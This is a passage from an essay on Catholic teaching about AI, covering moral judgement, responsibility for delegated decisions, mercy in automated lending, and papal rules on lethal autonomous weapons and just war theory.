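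The two passages don't contradict each other, because a future system might replicate moral discernment, in the sense of reliably producing the same answers, and still not discern anything. But then the Catholic argument doesn't depend on the word "currently". The same sentence in paragraph 32 lists the ability to form authentic relationships among the things AI cannot currently replicate, yet thirty paragraphs later the departments write, without that qualification, that AI "can only simulate" them. "Currently" was probably a drafter's caution about a fast-moving technology, and the argument as a whole depends on the claim that a machine can never discern.

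A parliament, though, may prefer the claim that machines cannot yet make moral judgements, because legislators can act on it without agreeing about the soul. They could forbid hospitals to rely on software that fails tests of moral reasoning, but they would have to review the ban each time the software improved. The claim that machines can never make moral judgements would not require such reviews, but the Church has to convince people who do not share its view of the mind.

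### The functionalist objection

Functionalists reject step 4. They hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this account, pain is roughly whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature wince, worry and pull away. Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher who gave the theory its classic form in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus could be in pain even though its brain is very unlike a human one. If mental states depend on organisation rather than material, a computer organised in the right way could understand, and perhaps judge.

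The departments describe functionalism as the view that reduces the mind to its functions and assumes that physics or mathematics can fully quantify them. Putnam did not need the assumption about physics, and he remarked that a being made of a body and a soul could fit his account. So denying that mathematics can capture the mind does not refute functionalism.

They also warn that people who think of intelligence in functional terms are tempted to value one another by the work they can do. They respond with the biblical claim that humans are made in the image of God, which gives an unborn child or an unconscious patient the same dignity as anyone else. This is a fair warning about habits of mind, but it isn't evidence against functionalism. Functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. It makes no claim about what a person is worth, and it could be true even if people draw bad lessons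 from it.

Better arguments for step 4 come from outside the Vatican texts. In 1980 John Searle, another American philosopher, asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese notes in Chinese symbols. His replies convince people outside that he knows the language, but he understands neither the notes nor his replies. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Functionalists usually answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

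James Ross made an argument closer to Aquinas in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He argued that a person who adds two numbers is definitely adding, whereas a calculator's behaviour always fits more than one rule. Everything the calculator has displayed is consistent with addition, but also with a rule that gives different results for numbers nobody has typed in yet, and nothing physical about the device determines which rule it follows. If thought is definite in a way that no physical process can be, then thinking is not wholly physical. Critics reply that human thought may be no more definite than the calculator's behaviour, or that a device's design and history determine which rule it follows.

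None of these arguments has ended the debate, so step 4 remains unproven for anyone who does not already believe that the intellect is spiritual. Functionalism implies that a suitably organised machine could make moral judgements, but a functionalist can still deny that any existing machine is organised that way.

### Artificial moral agents

Other philosophers would change step 1. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, which they called "mind-less morality". They fixed a level of abstraction (the set of features an observer chooses to look at) and asked what counts as an agent at that level. Their criteria were interactivity (the system and its surroundings act on each other), autonomy (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptability (experience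 can change the rules it operates by).

They imagined two such agents caring for a hospital patient. One kills her and the other cures her. An observer who sees only how the two respond, act and learn can call one deed evil and the other good without knowing which agent is a human and which is a program. On this proposal, an agent counts as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. People can hold a program to account by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, even though blaming it would make no sense.

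Critics objected to the method. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* disputes the use of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as tests, along with the notions of morality and agency behind them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to argue against the proposal, on the grounds that an observer who can see the code, as a program's designer can, may notice differences from a human moral agent that a user would miss. The choice of level does seem to decide whether a program counts as a moral agent, since an observer who ignores intentions will not find that they matter.

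Much of this disagreement is about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders grant that an artificial agent may lack exactly the things that the Vatican departments require of a moral agent. A Catholic could accept their description of the hospital and reply that they have described a cause of good and evil, such as a flood or a vaccine, rather than a moral agent. Their proposal does show that programs can help or harm people in ways that deserve moral scrutiny, whether or not the programs have minds.

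Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen reached a similar point from engineering in *Moral Machines* (2009). They argued that engineers need to make machines sensitive to moral considerations because machines already act in ways that have moral consequences, with no human on hand to correct them. They distinguished "operational morality", in which designers settle the values in advance, from "functional morality", in which the system itself can assess some of the morally significant features of a situation. Neither requires consciousness or free will. They considered giving machines explicit principles, letting them learn from cases, and combining the two. Their programme does not contradict the incapacity argument, because they wanted machines that behave acceptably and left full moral agency as a distant possibility.

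The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and challenges the idea that only humans can answer for what they do. It argues that a military robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so it should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that changed its conduct after a reprimand would be more useful than one that didn't. The Catholic reply would be that correcting one's conduct is not the same as feeling remorse. The dispute is again over whether answering for an action requires anything more than the right responses.

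### Acting for the right reasons

A person does not have to believe in souls to think that machines cannot make moral judgements. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two secular objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They thought that most people's aversion to these weapons was sound but that philosophers had defended it badly.

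They first argued that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules or a computational procedure. Judging well takes abilities such as moral imagination, or the capacity to see a fact as a moral consideration, and they held that robots cannot have these. This is very close to Leo's statement that moral judgement is not calculation. The argument is strongest against a robot that follows rules its programmers wrote down. A language model instead learns patterns from enormous quantities of human text, including the exceptions people make. Defenders of the argument can reply that the model is still computing, but that reply depends on step 4 as much as the Church's position does.

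Their other objection applies even if a robot always did what a morally excellent soldier would do. The robot would still not act for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all. They described a man who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war so that he can kill its members lawfully. Even if he hits only legitimate targets, something is badly wrong with what he does. They inferred that the robot's killing would also be deficient, even if no court could fault its choice of targets.

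This argument partly fills the gap at step 6, because it explains why a correct outcome might not be enough. The comparison is inexact, since the soldier is disturbing because he has bad reasons, and the robot has none. A landslide has no reasons either, and people don't accuse it of acting badly. Purves and colleagues also need to claim that a person subject to a grave decision is owed somebody's reasons. That is easier to accept for killing than for lending, though a baker refused a loan because the officer disliked her accent would have a grievance even if the figures justified the refusal.

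The objection also does not settle how much the missing reasons should matter. If the robot killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, many people would put the civilians first. The Church's absolute position on lethal force therefore needs other support. The argument may also apply more widely than its proponents intended. They hoped that it would not count against driverless cars and similar machines, but conceded that any good objection to autonomous weapons might. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, considered a wider range of decisions, including how to share out benefits and burdens. They found it plausible that robots will lack many capacities that human moral decisions need, such as empathy.

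### Why put values into a machine that cannot judge?

Leo XIV denies that moral judgement is calculation, and in the same paragraph of the encyclical he says he wants people to instil values in AI systems. These positions can seem inconsistent, as if he were asking for moral qualities in a machine that only calculates.

Francis had earlier told the G7 that no innovation is neutral, because the people who build a technology put their view of the world into it. The bank's software puts avoiding defaults ahead of giving people another chance, whether or not anyone at the bank discussed that priority. The makers can choose values well or badly, but they cannot leave them out. Good values in the design offer some protection when nobody is watching the system, and *Antiqua et Nova* warns that as systems learn more independently, people may find it harder to keep them serving human purposes.

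On this understanding, Leo is consistent. A hospital can install a medicine cabinet that will not release a lethal dose. It protects patients because pharmacists judged that it should, so the value is theirs rather than the cabinet's. A language model that declines to help a stalker could be the same kind of device, though far more complicated.

The comparison weakens as systems become more general. Pharmacists know which doses they are ruling out, but the makers of a general-purpose system cannot foresee most of the situations in which it will be used. In a new situation, its output partly reflects their values, but no person has judged that case. If moral judgement is more than calculation, instilled values are most likely to be inadequate in these cases. Leo can consistently hold that developers should make such a system as good as they can and that it still cannot make moral judgements.

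His two demands fit together best if one of the values that developers instil is a readiness to stop. Software built this way would send the baker's file to the loan officer, with the two missed payments marked as something to ask her about, instead of refusing her within seconds.

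## Why do responsibility and mercy call for a human decision-maker?

Even if the incapacity argument fails and the bank's software assesses loan applications as well as its best officer does, Catholic teachers would still want people to remain in charge of decisions like the refusal of the baker's loan. Somebody has to answer for the refusal, and the bank may owe her a hearing even when its forecast about her is right. These two reasons call for different arrangements, because a manager who answers for the software without ever opening a file can take responsibility for the decision but cannot show the baker mercy.

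### Who answers for a delegated decision

The Vatican departments start from the claim, in paragraph 44 of *Antiqua et Nova*, that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents, not artificial ones". To cause something morally is to bring it about freely and so be responsible for it. A footnote cites the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which calls a person who acts deliberately the father of his acts.

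If only persons can own a decision in this sense, a manager cannot pass that ownership to a machine. When she delegates lending to a deputy, she shares responsibility with someone who can refuse an unfair instruction or feel ashamed of having followed it. Software can do neither, so if she uses it instead, she can share responsibility only with the other people involved. Among these, the departments name developers, producers, managers and overseers first, and then users. They want accountability at every stage and companies to remain answerable for the consequences. They also admit that deep neural networks make it hard to trace how a result came about, and that the harm may not show for years.

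This argument rules out arrangements in which no person answers for a decision. The bank cannot simply tell the baker that the computer refused her. Nor could a parliament solve the problem by making the software legally responsible, if that freed the people behind it from responsibility. But the argument, like the Rome Call's principle of responsibility, is compatible with automatic refusals if the manager who answers for them understands what the software does, watches its results and can stop it.

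Francis went further in his speech to the G7, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), saying that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". The departments quote that sentence only in a footnote, in support of their own milder statement that ultimate responsibility should rest with human decision-makers. It is easier to leave a person responsible for a decision than to have a person make it. Francis also gave a different reason: he feared that people would lose the ability to make decisions "about themselves and their lives". But a human officer who refuses the baker also limits what she can do with her life, so his reason is a stronger argument against a society run by machines than for having this officer read her file.

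The departments do give a fuller idea of responsibility in paragraph 47, where they borrow Francis's phrase "responsibility for the care for others", which he called more than accounting for results. A manager who publishes her refusal rates and compensates the victims of errors has accounted for results, but she has not cared for the baker, because she doesn't know that the baker exists. Responsibility in this sense is close to mercy, and it is much harder to fulfil from a distance.

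### The responsibility gap

If all that matters is having someone to blame, a machine could make the decision and its designer or operator could take the blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether blame can be assigned this way.

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a learning machine can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

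The gap supports the Catholic case by giving people a reason not to delegate, but it also raises a problem. In paragraph 46, the departments state as fact that those who follow a system's results "are ultimately responsible". If Matthias is right, this is sometimes false. Their position is stronger as a demand that people not hand a decision to a system when nobody could fairly answer for what it does.

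*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) dismisses the responsibility gap as a "mirage". It argues that a system either has the full capacity to govern itself by norms or has none of it, and that systems that merely optimise have none. All responsibility therefore stays with people. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking the output.

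That argument reaches almost the same conclusion as the Church without mentioning a soul, but it is missing a step. Showing that a machine is blameless does not prove that a human is to blame, just as usually nobody is to blame when lightning starts a fire. A better answer to Matthias is that people can be at fault for using a system whose behaviour they cannot foresee. A bank that runs software it does not understand on thousands of applicants has taken a risk, and it can be held responsible for that even if nobody there could have predicted the baker's refusal. Similarly, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that evidence of negligent policies might shift the balance of blame.

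The same paper warns that people instinctively look for a human scapegoat, and that a chain of responsibility running through many AI agents may have no single endpoint. Scapegoating is a danger for the Catholic position because a bank could name the officer who clicks through two hundred refusals in a morning as the responsible human, although he has less power over the outcome than anyone above him. The named person therefore needs enough control over the outcome to deserve the blame.

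Human institutions have responsibility gaps too. Suppose three officers consider the baker's loan, and the bank refuses only if it finds both that the oven will not pay for itself and that she is unreliable. The first officer believes both. The second believes only that the oven will not pay for itself, and the third only that she is unreliable, so both would lend. If the officers vote on the two points separately, each point passes by two votes to one, and the bank refuses the loan even though two of the three officers would have made it. Those two can truthfully say they favoured the loan, and the first can say he had only one vote.

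Philosophers call this kind of case a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees that a decision procedure of this type must be a dictatorship, in which a single person determines the outcome, if it leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility. Requiring one fully answerable person for every decision would therefore rule out many panels and committees as well as the software. The departments' wording, with accountability at each stage, is more realistic, though it accepts some fragmentation.

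AI agents can leave a wider gap in responsibility than a committee does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for them may become so diffuse that it loses its force. An agent's owner may die while the agent keeps working, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Naming a responsible person at launch does little good in either case. Delegation under a named person is acceptable only while that person is alive, traceable and able to switch the system off.

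### Sharing responsibility with something humans made

In paragraph 111, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* considers how avoiding responsibility affects the person who avoids it. It quotes Nicholas Berdyaev, a twentieth-century Russian religious philosopher: "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine." On this argument, the bank manager who tells the baker that "the system decided" also wrongs herself, because she treats her own freedom as if it did not exist.

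Berdyaev was criticizing a slightly different mistake, that of blaming machines for personal and social troubles. He thought that rejecting technology completely was futile, and he reminded admirers of the old rural life that it had rested on serfdom. He wanted people to keep their machines but subordinate technology to spiritual values. The departments' use of him is still fair, because people who blame a machine for society's ills and people who use one to avoid responsibility at work both treat something humans made and chose to use as if it had acted on its own.

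In paragraph 105, the departments connect this evasion with idolatry, the worship of a created thing in place of God. They warn against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which people might "share existence and responsibilities". They think AI may prove more seductive than the idols of Psalm 115, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI at least gives the illusion of speaking. They add that people who deify AI are really worshipping humanity and end up enslaved to their own work.

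They cite, among other biblical passages, the start of Exodus 32, where Aaron makes a golden calf for the Israelites. What follows, which they do not cite, fits their argument even better. When Moses demands an explanation, Aaron says that he threw the people's gold into the fire and the calf came out, although he had shaped it himself with a tool.

People can treat AI as an idol by deferring to it without question, even if they would never worship it. Francis described this problem to the G7 as an unconscious assumption that the results of a calculating mechanism have "unquestionable certainty and unquestionable universality". A loan officer who would readily question a colleague's judgment but never a risk score is treating the score as an authority over himself. The idolatry argument rules out this deference but still allows people to use AI as a tool that they check and overrule. Someone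 who doesn't believe in God can share the worry about deference, though the charge of idolatry will mean little to them.

### Mercy and the possibility of conversion

The main text on mercy is the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, given on 27 March 2023. Francis told the participants that they could not allow algorithms to exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness" and, above all, the hope that people can change. The departments repeat the passage in paragraph 94 of their note. Leo XIV teaches in *Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraphs 102 and 128) that because people can change, data about their past must not determine their future.

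Francis objected that companies often collect the data secretly and that social prejudice can contaminate it. Better data would answer those objections, but not his objection to using people's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change.

Both complaints appear in the prisoner example from Francis's G7 speech, where software helps a judge decide on home confinement. The software may use the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an unpaid parking fine from years ago can count against him. A careful developer could remove all of these and leave an accurate record of his crimes, but Francis would still object to giving a machine "the last word concerning a person's future".

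This view draws on the Catholic doctrine of grace, God's free and unearned help. Conversion means turning away from sin and back to God, in conduct as well as in feeling. Catholics believe that God acts first and that the person can accept or refuse his help. What someone becomes therefore depends partly on grace, which appears in no record, and partly on a choice she has not yet made. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus invites himself to the house of Zacchaeus, a rich tax collector. Zacchaeus then promises half his possessions to the poor and a fourfold repayment to anyone he has cheated, which nobody would have predicted from his accounts.

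Forgiveness in Catholic practice also does not depend on predicting whether a person will sin again. A priest can absolve a man who confesses the same sin for the twentieth time, even if he privately expects the man to repeat it, as long as the man is sorry and means to stop.

The mercy argument holds even if the score is perfectly calibrated, because the doctrine concerns how to treat applicants. It forbids treating anyone who shares the baker's score as someone whose character is settled. It doesn't imply that the statisticians left out a variable for grace, so a Catholic has no religious reason to doubt such a score.

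In the same 2023 address, Francis criticised a false idea of merit, in which the rich mistake their advantages for achievements and blame the poor for their poverty. He did not apply this to credit records, but it fits them well, because a record accurately shows what a borrower paid but leaves out what money the borrower had. A baker with savings or wealthy parents could have gone into hospital that spring without missing a payment.

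The phrase about the "last word" suggests a moderate reading of the mercy argument, in which a person's past may count against them but may not settle the decision by itself. A stricter reading, in which the past could never count against anyone, would make it hard for banks to lend or parole boards to work. On the moderate reading, a refusal may not become final until someone with the power to overturn it has considered the case. The officer may use the score, ring the baker, hear about the hospital and still say no. This reading also allows automatic approvals, because an approved applicant needs no forgiveness.

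Some mercy works through rules that a machine can apply. The bank could program its software to ignore missed payments after six years, for example. In the Bible, Deuteronomy 15 similarly tells creditors to release debts every seventh year, without asking whether the debtor deserves it. A more capable system might even call the baker and find reasons for leniency that no rule-maker had thought of.

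The argument from mercy depends partly on what mercy is. If mercy is only leniency in the right cases, an accurate machine could supply it. If mercy is a person's decision not to hold something against another when they could, a machine would have to be capable of making such a decision, and the Church's reasons for denying that it can belong to the incapacity argument. The argument from mercy therefore doesn't require any doubt about the machine's accuracy, though it still relies on some doubt about its nature.

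### Who counts as worthy

In paragraphs 103 and 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo moves from the refusal of one person to the sorting of a whole society. He teaches that letting an algorithm select who is worthy, with nobody answering for the selection, changes the limits of what is possible for people.

If one bank with a 15 per cent limit denies the baker a loan, she can try another, unless every bank in the country has bought the same software. Then no bank would lend her the money for her oven, even though no parliament decided that people with her record should not own bakeries. Francis had already told the G7 that technology always involves "an arrangement of power" that enables some people to act and prevents others from acting, and a widely used score is a clear example.

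Leo's argument depends on the word "worthy". In Catholic teaching every person has the same dignity, so no ranking can measure it. But a bank that refuses a loan is usually estimating whether the applicant will repay, not judging the applicant's worth. The argument is stronger when one score determines access to many opportunities, or to something people need for a decent life. It rules out general rankings of persons but allows narrow tests for narrow purposes. Some sorting may even serve dignity, since the Vatican departments welcome AI that helps organisations find people in need and counter discrimination.

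On its own, this is a weak argument for a human decision-maker. A committee of officials who ranked citizens by worth would offend against dignity just as badly, even if every member signed the list. Leo's complaint that nobody answers for the selection belongs to the argument from responsibility, but he also gives a reason to make someone answer for the combined effect of all the refusals. An officer reading one file at a time cannot see that effect, so the bank or its regulator also needs people who examine the whole system.

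### Rules without mercy, and mercy without rules

Many human officials show no mercy. A benefits clerk who rejects a form because it arrived a day late has not considered the applicant's circumstances, and software could apply the same rule faster.

Catholic teaching has long criticised that sort of clerk. Thomas Aquinas argued that lawmakers write rules for what usually happens, so following them to the letter is sometimes unjust. For example, people should return what others have left with them for safekeeping, but not when a madman asks for his sword back. Aquinas called the virtue of handling such exceptions *epikeia*, or equity, and counted it as part of justice. By this standard, it is not enough to put a person in the clerk's post if that person has no power to make exceptions.

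Even in a strict office, though, a person can sometimes do what the rule-makers never planned. A bus driver lets a child who has lost her fare ride home in the snow. A clerk puts a late form in yesterday's pile, or complains to her manager that the deadline penalizes people who are in hospital. Automation can remove those possibilities without anyone noticing they existed. But where an employer has already taken away all discretion and records every call, the baker gains almost nothing from hearing a person read out the refusal, unless the employer first changes the job to let that person do more.

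Officials can also use discretion unfairly. The officer who hears about the hospital may warm to the baker because she reminds him of his sister, then treat the next applicant curtly because of his accent. Someone from a group that bank managers used to turn away might reasonably prefer the score. Francis's complaint about contaminated data strengthens this objection, because the prejudice in the records came from people, including officials using their discretion. Neither his 2023 address nor the departments' paragraph on scoring compares prejudice in the software with prejudice among the officers.

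The bank can reduce the problem without abolishing discretion. It can let officers overrule refusals but not approvals, although they could still favour people they like. It can let every refused applicant appeal to a second officer, and use software to check whether the exceptions cluster by postcode or ethnic group. Above all, it can require written reasons. If an officer writes "She was in hospital when she missed the payments", a second officer can check that reason and apply it to the next applicant in the same position. An officer who can write only that he liked her has no such reason, and the bank should not count his exception as mercy.

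## What does Catholic teaching forbid in the use of lethal force?

The popes have set their strictest rule for killing, which, unlike the bank's refusal of the baker's loan, cannot be reversed. People may not hand the decision to kill to a machine. Armies may still use AI for much else, so how the rule applies depends on when a soldier who relies on software has handed over that decision.

### From Francis's demand to Leo's rule

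Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He urged governments to rethink the development of lethal autonomous weapons and to ban their use, starting with a commitment to greater human control.

The Vatican departments repeated that sentence in *Antiqua et Nova* and gave several reasons for it (paragraphs 99 to 101). One is the incapacity argument, that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. The others concern what people do once they have such weapons. Remote control has already weakened people's sense of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it. Autonomous weapons also make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that force is a last resort, and they could set off an arms race. The departments also share some AI researchers' fear that it is a small step from machines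 that kill precisely to machines that threaten whole regions or humanity itself.

In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV wrote that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", because moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person".

Francis's sentence is about what a machine does, while Leo's is about what people do with one. Leo's therefore covers a commander who entrusts a killing to unarmed software by striking whoever it lists. His word "irreversible" also extends the rule beyond killing and, on its face, beyond war.

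Leo has since used looser wording, saying on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). A person can oversee a system that makes the decisions itself, so taken alone this would permit more than paragraph 198 does. But he probably did not mean to relax the rule, because in the same remarks he encouraged states to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons at their November talks in Geneva.

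### Criteria and requirements

Leo wrote in paragraph 199 that "a generic type of ethics" is not enough for weapons that use AI. Angelus News' *Pope Leo* (2026) sets out the criteria he listed instead:

- **Personal responsibility.** There must be an "identifiable and verifiable" chain of people who answer for the system, from those who design and train it to those who authorise and use it.
- **Time for judgement.** People need a "moral timeframe" for irreversible decisions, and speed and efficiency must never be their supreme motive.
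- **Protection of civilians.** Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless people.

In paragraph 200 he added requirements that he called non-negotiable:

- **Traceable decisions.** Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision came about, so that blame does not disappear into "the machine".
- **Effective human control.** The decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and nobody may delegate it to opaque or automated processes.
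- **A shared international framework.** Governments must agree on rules that restrain the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

The two lists overlap, because a chain of responsibility is of little use if nobody can trace the decision afterwards, and an officer who has no time to judge has no effective control.

### One hundred and eighty targets in an hour

Suppose an army's software combines phone records, drone video and informers' reports into a list of people it classes as enemy fighters. For each one, an officer sees a name, a position on a map, a confidence score and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby. He approves 180 targets in an hour, which leaves him 20 seconds for each, and missiles follow within minutes. If 95 per cent of the people on the list are fighters, about nine of the 180 are not.

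This case is invented, but its pace is plausible. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

| Leo's rule | What happens in the example | Result |
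|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility (199) | The army can name the officer and his commander, and the software's makers if it kept records | Passes on paper |
| Time for judgement (199) | The length of the list sets the pace | Fails |
| Protection of civilians (199) | The officer cannot question the score or find out who else is in the building | Fails |
| Traceable decisions (200) | The log holds the data, the score and the click, but no reason for the click | Fails, though better records would help |
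| Effective human control (200) | The officer may refuse any target but has almost nothing on which to base a refusal | Fails |
| Shared international framework (200) | Governments have agreed no treaty on such systems | Unmet, but by governments rather than the officer |

Leo sets no minimum time for deliberation, and it would be odd if he did. A sentry who sees a gunman raise his rifle has perhaps two seconds to act, and nobody blames him for not deliberating, because the gunman forced the pace. In the example, the commander chose the pace because he wanted to strike everyone on the list within the hour, which made efficiency the supreme motive. More time alone would not solve the problem if the officer still had only the same score to look at.

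An army could make the officer a scapegoat, as the bank could its loan officer. But Leo also holds responsible the people who design, train and authorise the system, so the commander who demanded 180 approvals an hour cannot shift the blame to the officer who gave them.

If the last row's requirement of a shared framework is non-negotiable, no army can use AI for lethal force until governments agree on one, however carefully its officers work. It makes more sense to read the requirement as a duty on governments, but then it is a different kind of requirement from the two listed beside it, which an army can meet on its own.

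A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not prohibit this arrangement, because a human approves every strike. Paragraph 198 does forbid it, since approval at this pace amounts to delegation. To comply, officers would have to review each target more slowly. If an honest review takes 20 minutes, 180 reviews take 60 hours of officers' time, so the army would need either 60 officers for that hour or far fewer strikes.

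### Does the rule cover a missile interceptor?

Missiles fired at a city can arrive within tens of seconds and several at a time, so the crew of a defensive battery may switch it to automatic. The battery then detects and selects targets and fires without anyone approving each shot. It appears to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon in *Antiqua et Nova*, which is a system that identifies and strikes targets "without direct human intervention".

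The missile-defence battery does not break Francis's rule, because an incoming missile is not a human being. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that use AI to find and kill people or destroy infrastructure, and a missile in flight is neither. Leo's wording is harder to reconcile with the battery. Destroying a missile is irreversible, so a literal reading of paragraph 198 could forbid it. But he gives recognising "the other as a person" as a reason for the rule, which makes sense only if a person could be harmed. In paragraph 183 he also accepts that AI can improve the defence and protection of civilians.

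Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo who studies just war, gave a similar answer in an interview with katolsk.no (2026). He said it is good that AI air defences protect people from missiles. He supports Leo's requirements but thinks that control does not require continuous human intervention. On that view, the crew exercises control by deciding where to place the battery, what it may shoot at, and when to turn it on and off.

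An engineering distinction supports him. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot separates automated systems, which follow clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous sensor data, from autonomous ones, which have to deal with uncertainty about an unstructured world. Identifying a fast object on a ballistic path towards a city is close to the automated end, while judging whether a man walking down a street with something long in his hand is a threat involves much more uncertainty.

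The case changes when the target may have people inside. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. When a battery might shoot at a crewed aircraft, the decision to fire is a lethal one whatever the battery's purpose, so the crew would need to make it themselves. Debris raises a similar problem over a crowded district, where it could kill people on the ground.

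Calling a system defensive does not settle whether its use is permitted. Leo warns in paragraph 198 that AI can turn defence into "threat prediction". That paragraph applies in full to software that recommends killing a rocket crew because the crew's movements resemble preparations for a launch, since the software is predicting what those men will do.

### What is "outdated" about just war theory?

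An interception is plainly defence, but governments also claim to be defending themselves in wars that others call aggression. Catholics have long used just war theory to judge such claims, but Leo called the theory "now outdated" in paragraph 192.

Just war theory goes back to Augustine in the fifth century, and Thomas Aquinas organized it in the thirteenth. Its rules on going to war are called *jus ad bellum*. The Catechism allows war only if the aggressor is doing lasting, grave and certain damage, other means of stopping him have failed, the defenders have serious prospects of success, and their weapons will not cause worse evils than the one they remove. The rules on how soldiers fight are called *jus in bello*. Soldiers must not target civilians, and their force must be proportionate.

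Leo complained that people had "all too often" used just war theory "to justify any kind of war", though he upheld "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". His complaint came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, invoked the theory to defend the war. On 6 June, flying to Madrid, Leo explained that the theory was dated because it came from centuries when people "couldn't imagine the weapons", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). Yet he still used its criteria that day, telling a reporter who asked about Iran that "the criteria for a just war are not present" there, as Dawn (2026) reported.

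Catholic scholars disagree about what Pope Leo meant. In The Straits Times' *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts*, Reuters reported that he had repudiated just war theory. Marie Dennis, a former leader of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, welcomed the encyclical for exposing "the fiction of a 'just war'". Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, a close ally of Leo, told Reuters that the theory was always meant as "a restraint, not a permission slip", so in his view the fault lies in its misuse. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who helped present the encyclical, thought that Leo wanted to place the theory within wider criteria for building peace.

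Reichberg thinks only one idea is outdated, the "war of choice", which nineteenth-century states regarded as a legitimate way to settle disputes. He cites Pius XII, who in 1944 rejected war as a means of solving international conflicts, and John XXIII, who wrote in 1963 that modern weapons had made it senseless to repair an injustice by war. When Reichberg once described Ukraine as fighting a just defensive war, an archbishop who agreed with him about Ukraine objected only to the word "war": "That's not war, that's defense."

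Tobias Winright, a moral theologian in Ireland, likewise denies that Leo has made Catholics pacifists. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, Winright (2026) finds the theory's criteria throughout the encyclical. Leo appeals to last resort in paragraph 197, to the protection of non-combatants in 199, and to proportionality in 203. Winright would rather the Church teach the criteria more rigorously than call them outdated, and he repeats the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's remark that the Ten Commandments do not become irrelevant because people violate them.

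Leo's critics use the same evidence against him. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) sees few alternatives that could guide war if the theory were abandoned: a utilitarianism that approves whatever achieves one's goals efficiently, or a realism that puts war outside ethics. It also quotes the scholar Daniel Mahoney's description of Leo's position as "functional pacifism", but grants that the encyclical does not rule out self-defence. Catholic Culture's *No, the just-war tradition is not ‘outdated’* would have accepted a call to update the theory but objects to discarding it.

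Reichberg and Winright have the better reading, mainly because under the alternative Leo contradicts himself within a few paragraphs and again on the plane to Madrid. But their reading leaves unclear whether a country may use force to rescue another country's people, because "self-defense in the strictest sense", taken literally, covers repelling an invasion but not such a rescue. John Paul II taught in 2000 that when an aggressor is overwhelming a civilian population and other means have failed, it is legitimate "and even obligatory" to disarm him. Leo neither repeats nor withdraws that teaching in paragraph 192, an omission that would matter most in cases of genocide.

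Winright (2024), in *Catholic Social Teaching on War and Peace*, notes that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, said in 2024 that the concept of just war needed review. Pope Leo made "overcoming" the theory a theme of the cardinals' meeting in June 2026. In November, Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?*, described a review still under way and quoted a writer in The Atlantic who expected it to produce a "successor theory".

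The officer with 180 targets does not have to wait for the outcome. Leo stated his criteria for weapons as rules in their own right, so they apply whether or not the war is just. The law of armed conflict also binds the officer independently. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* points out that just war doctrine is a moral tradition that helped shape that law but is not a source of it.

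### Would machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

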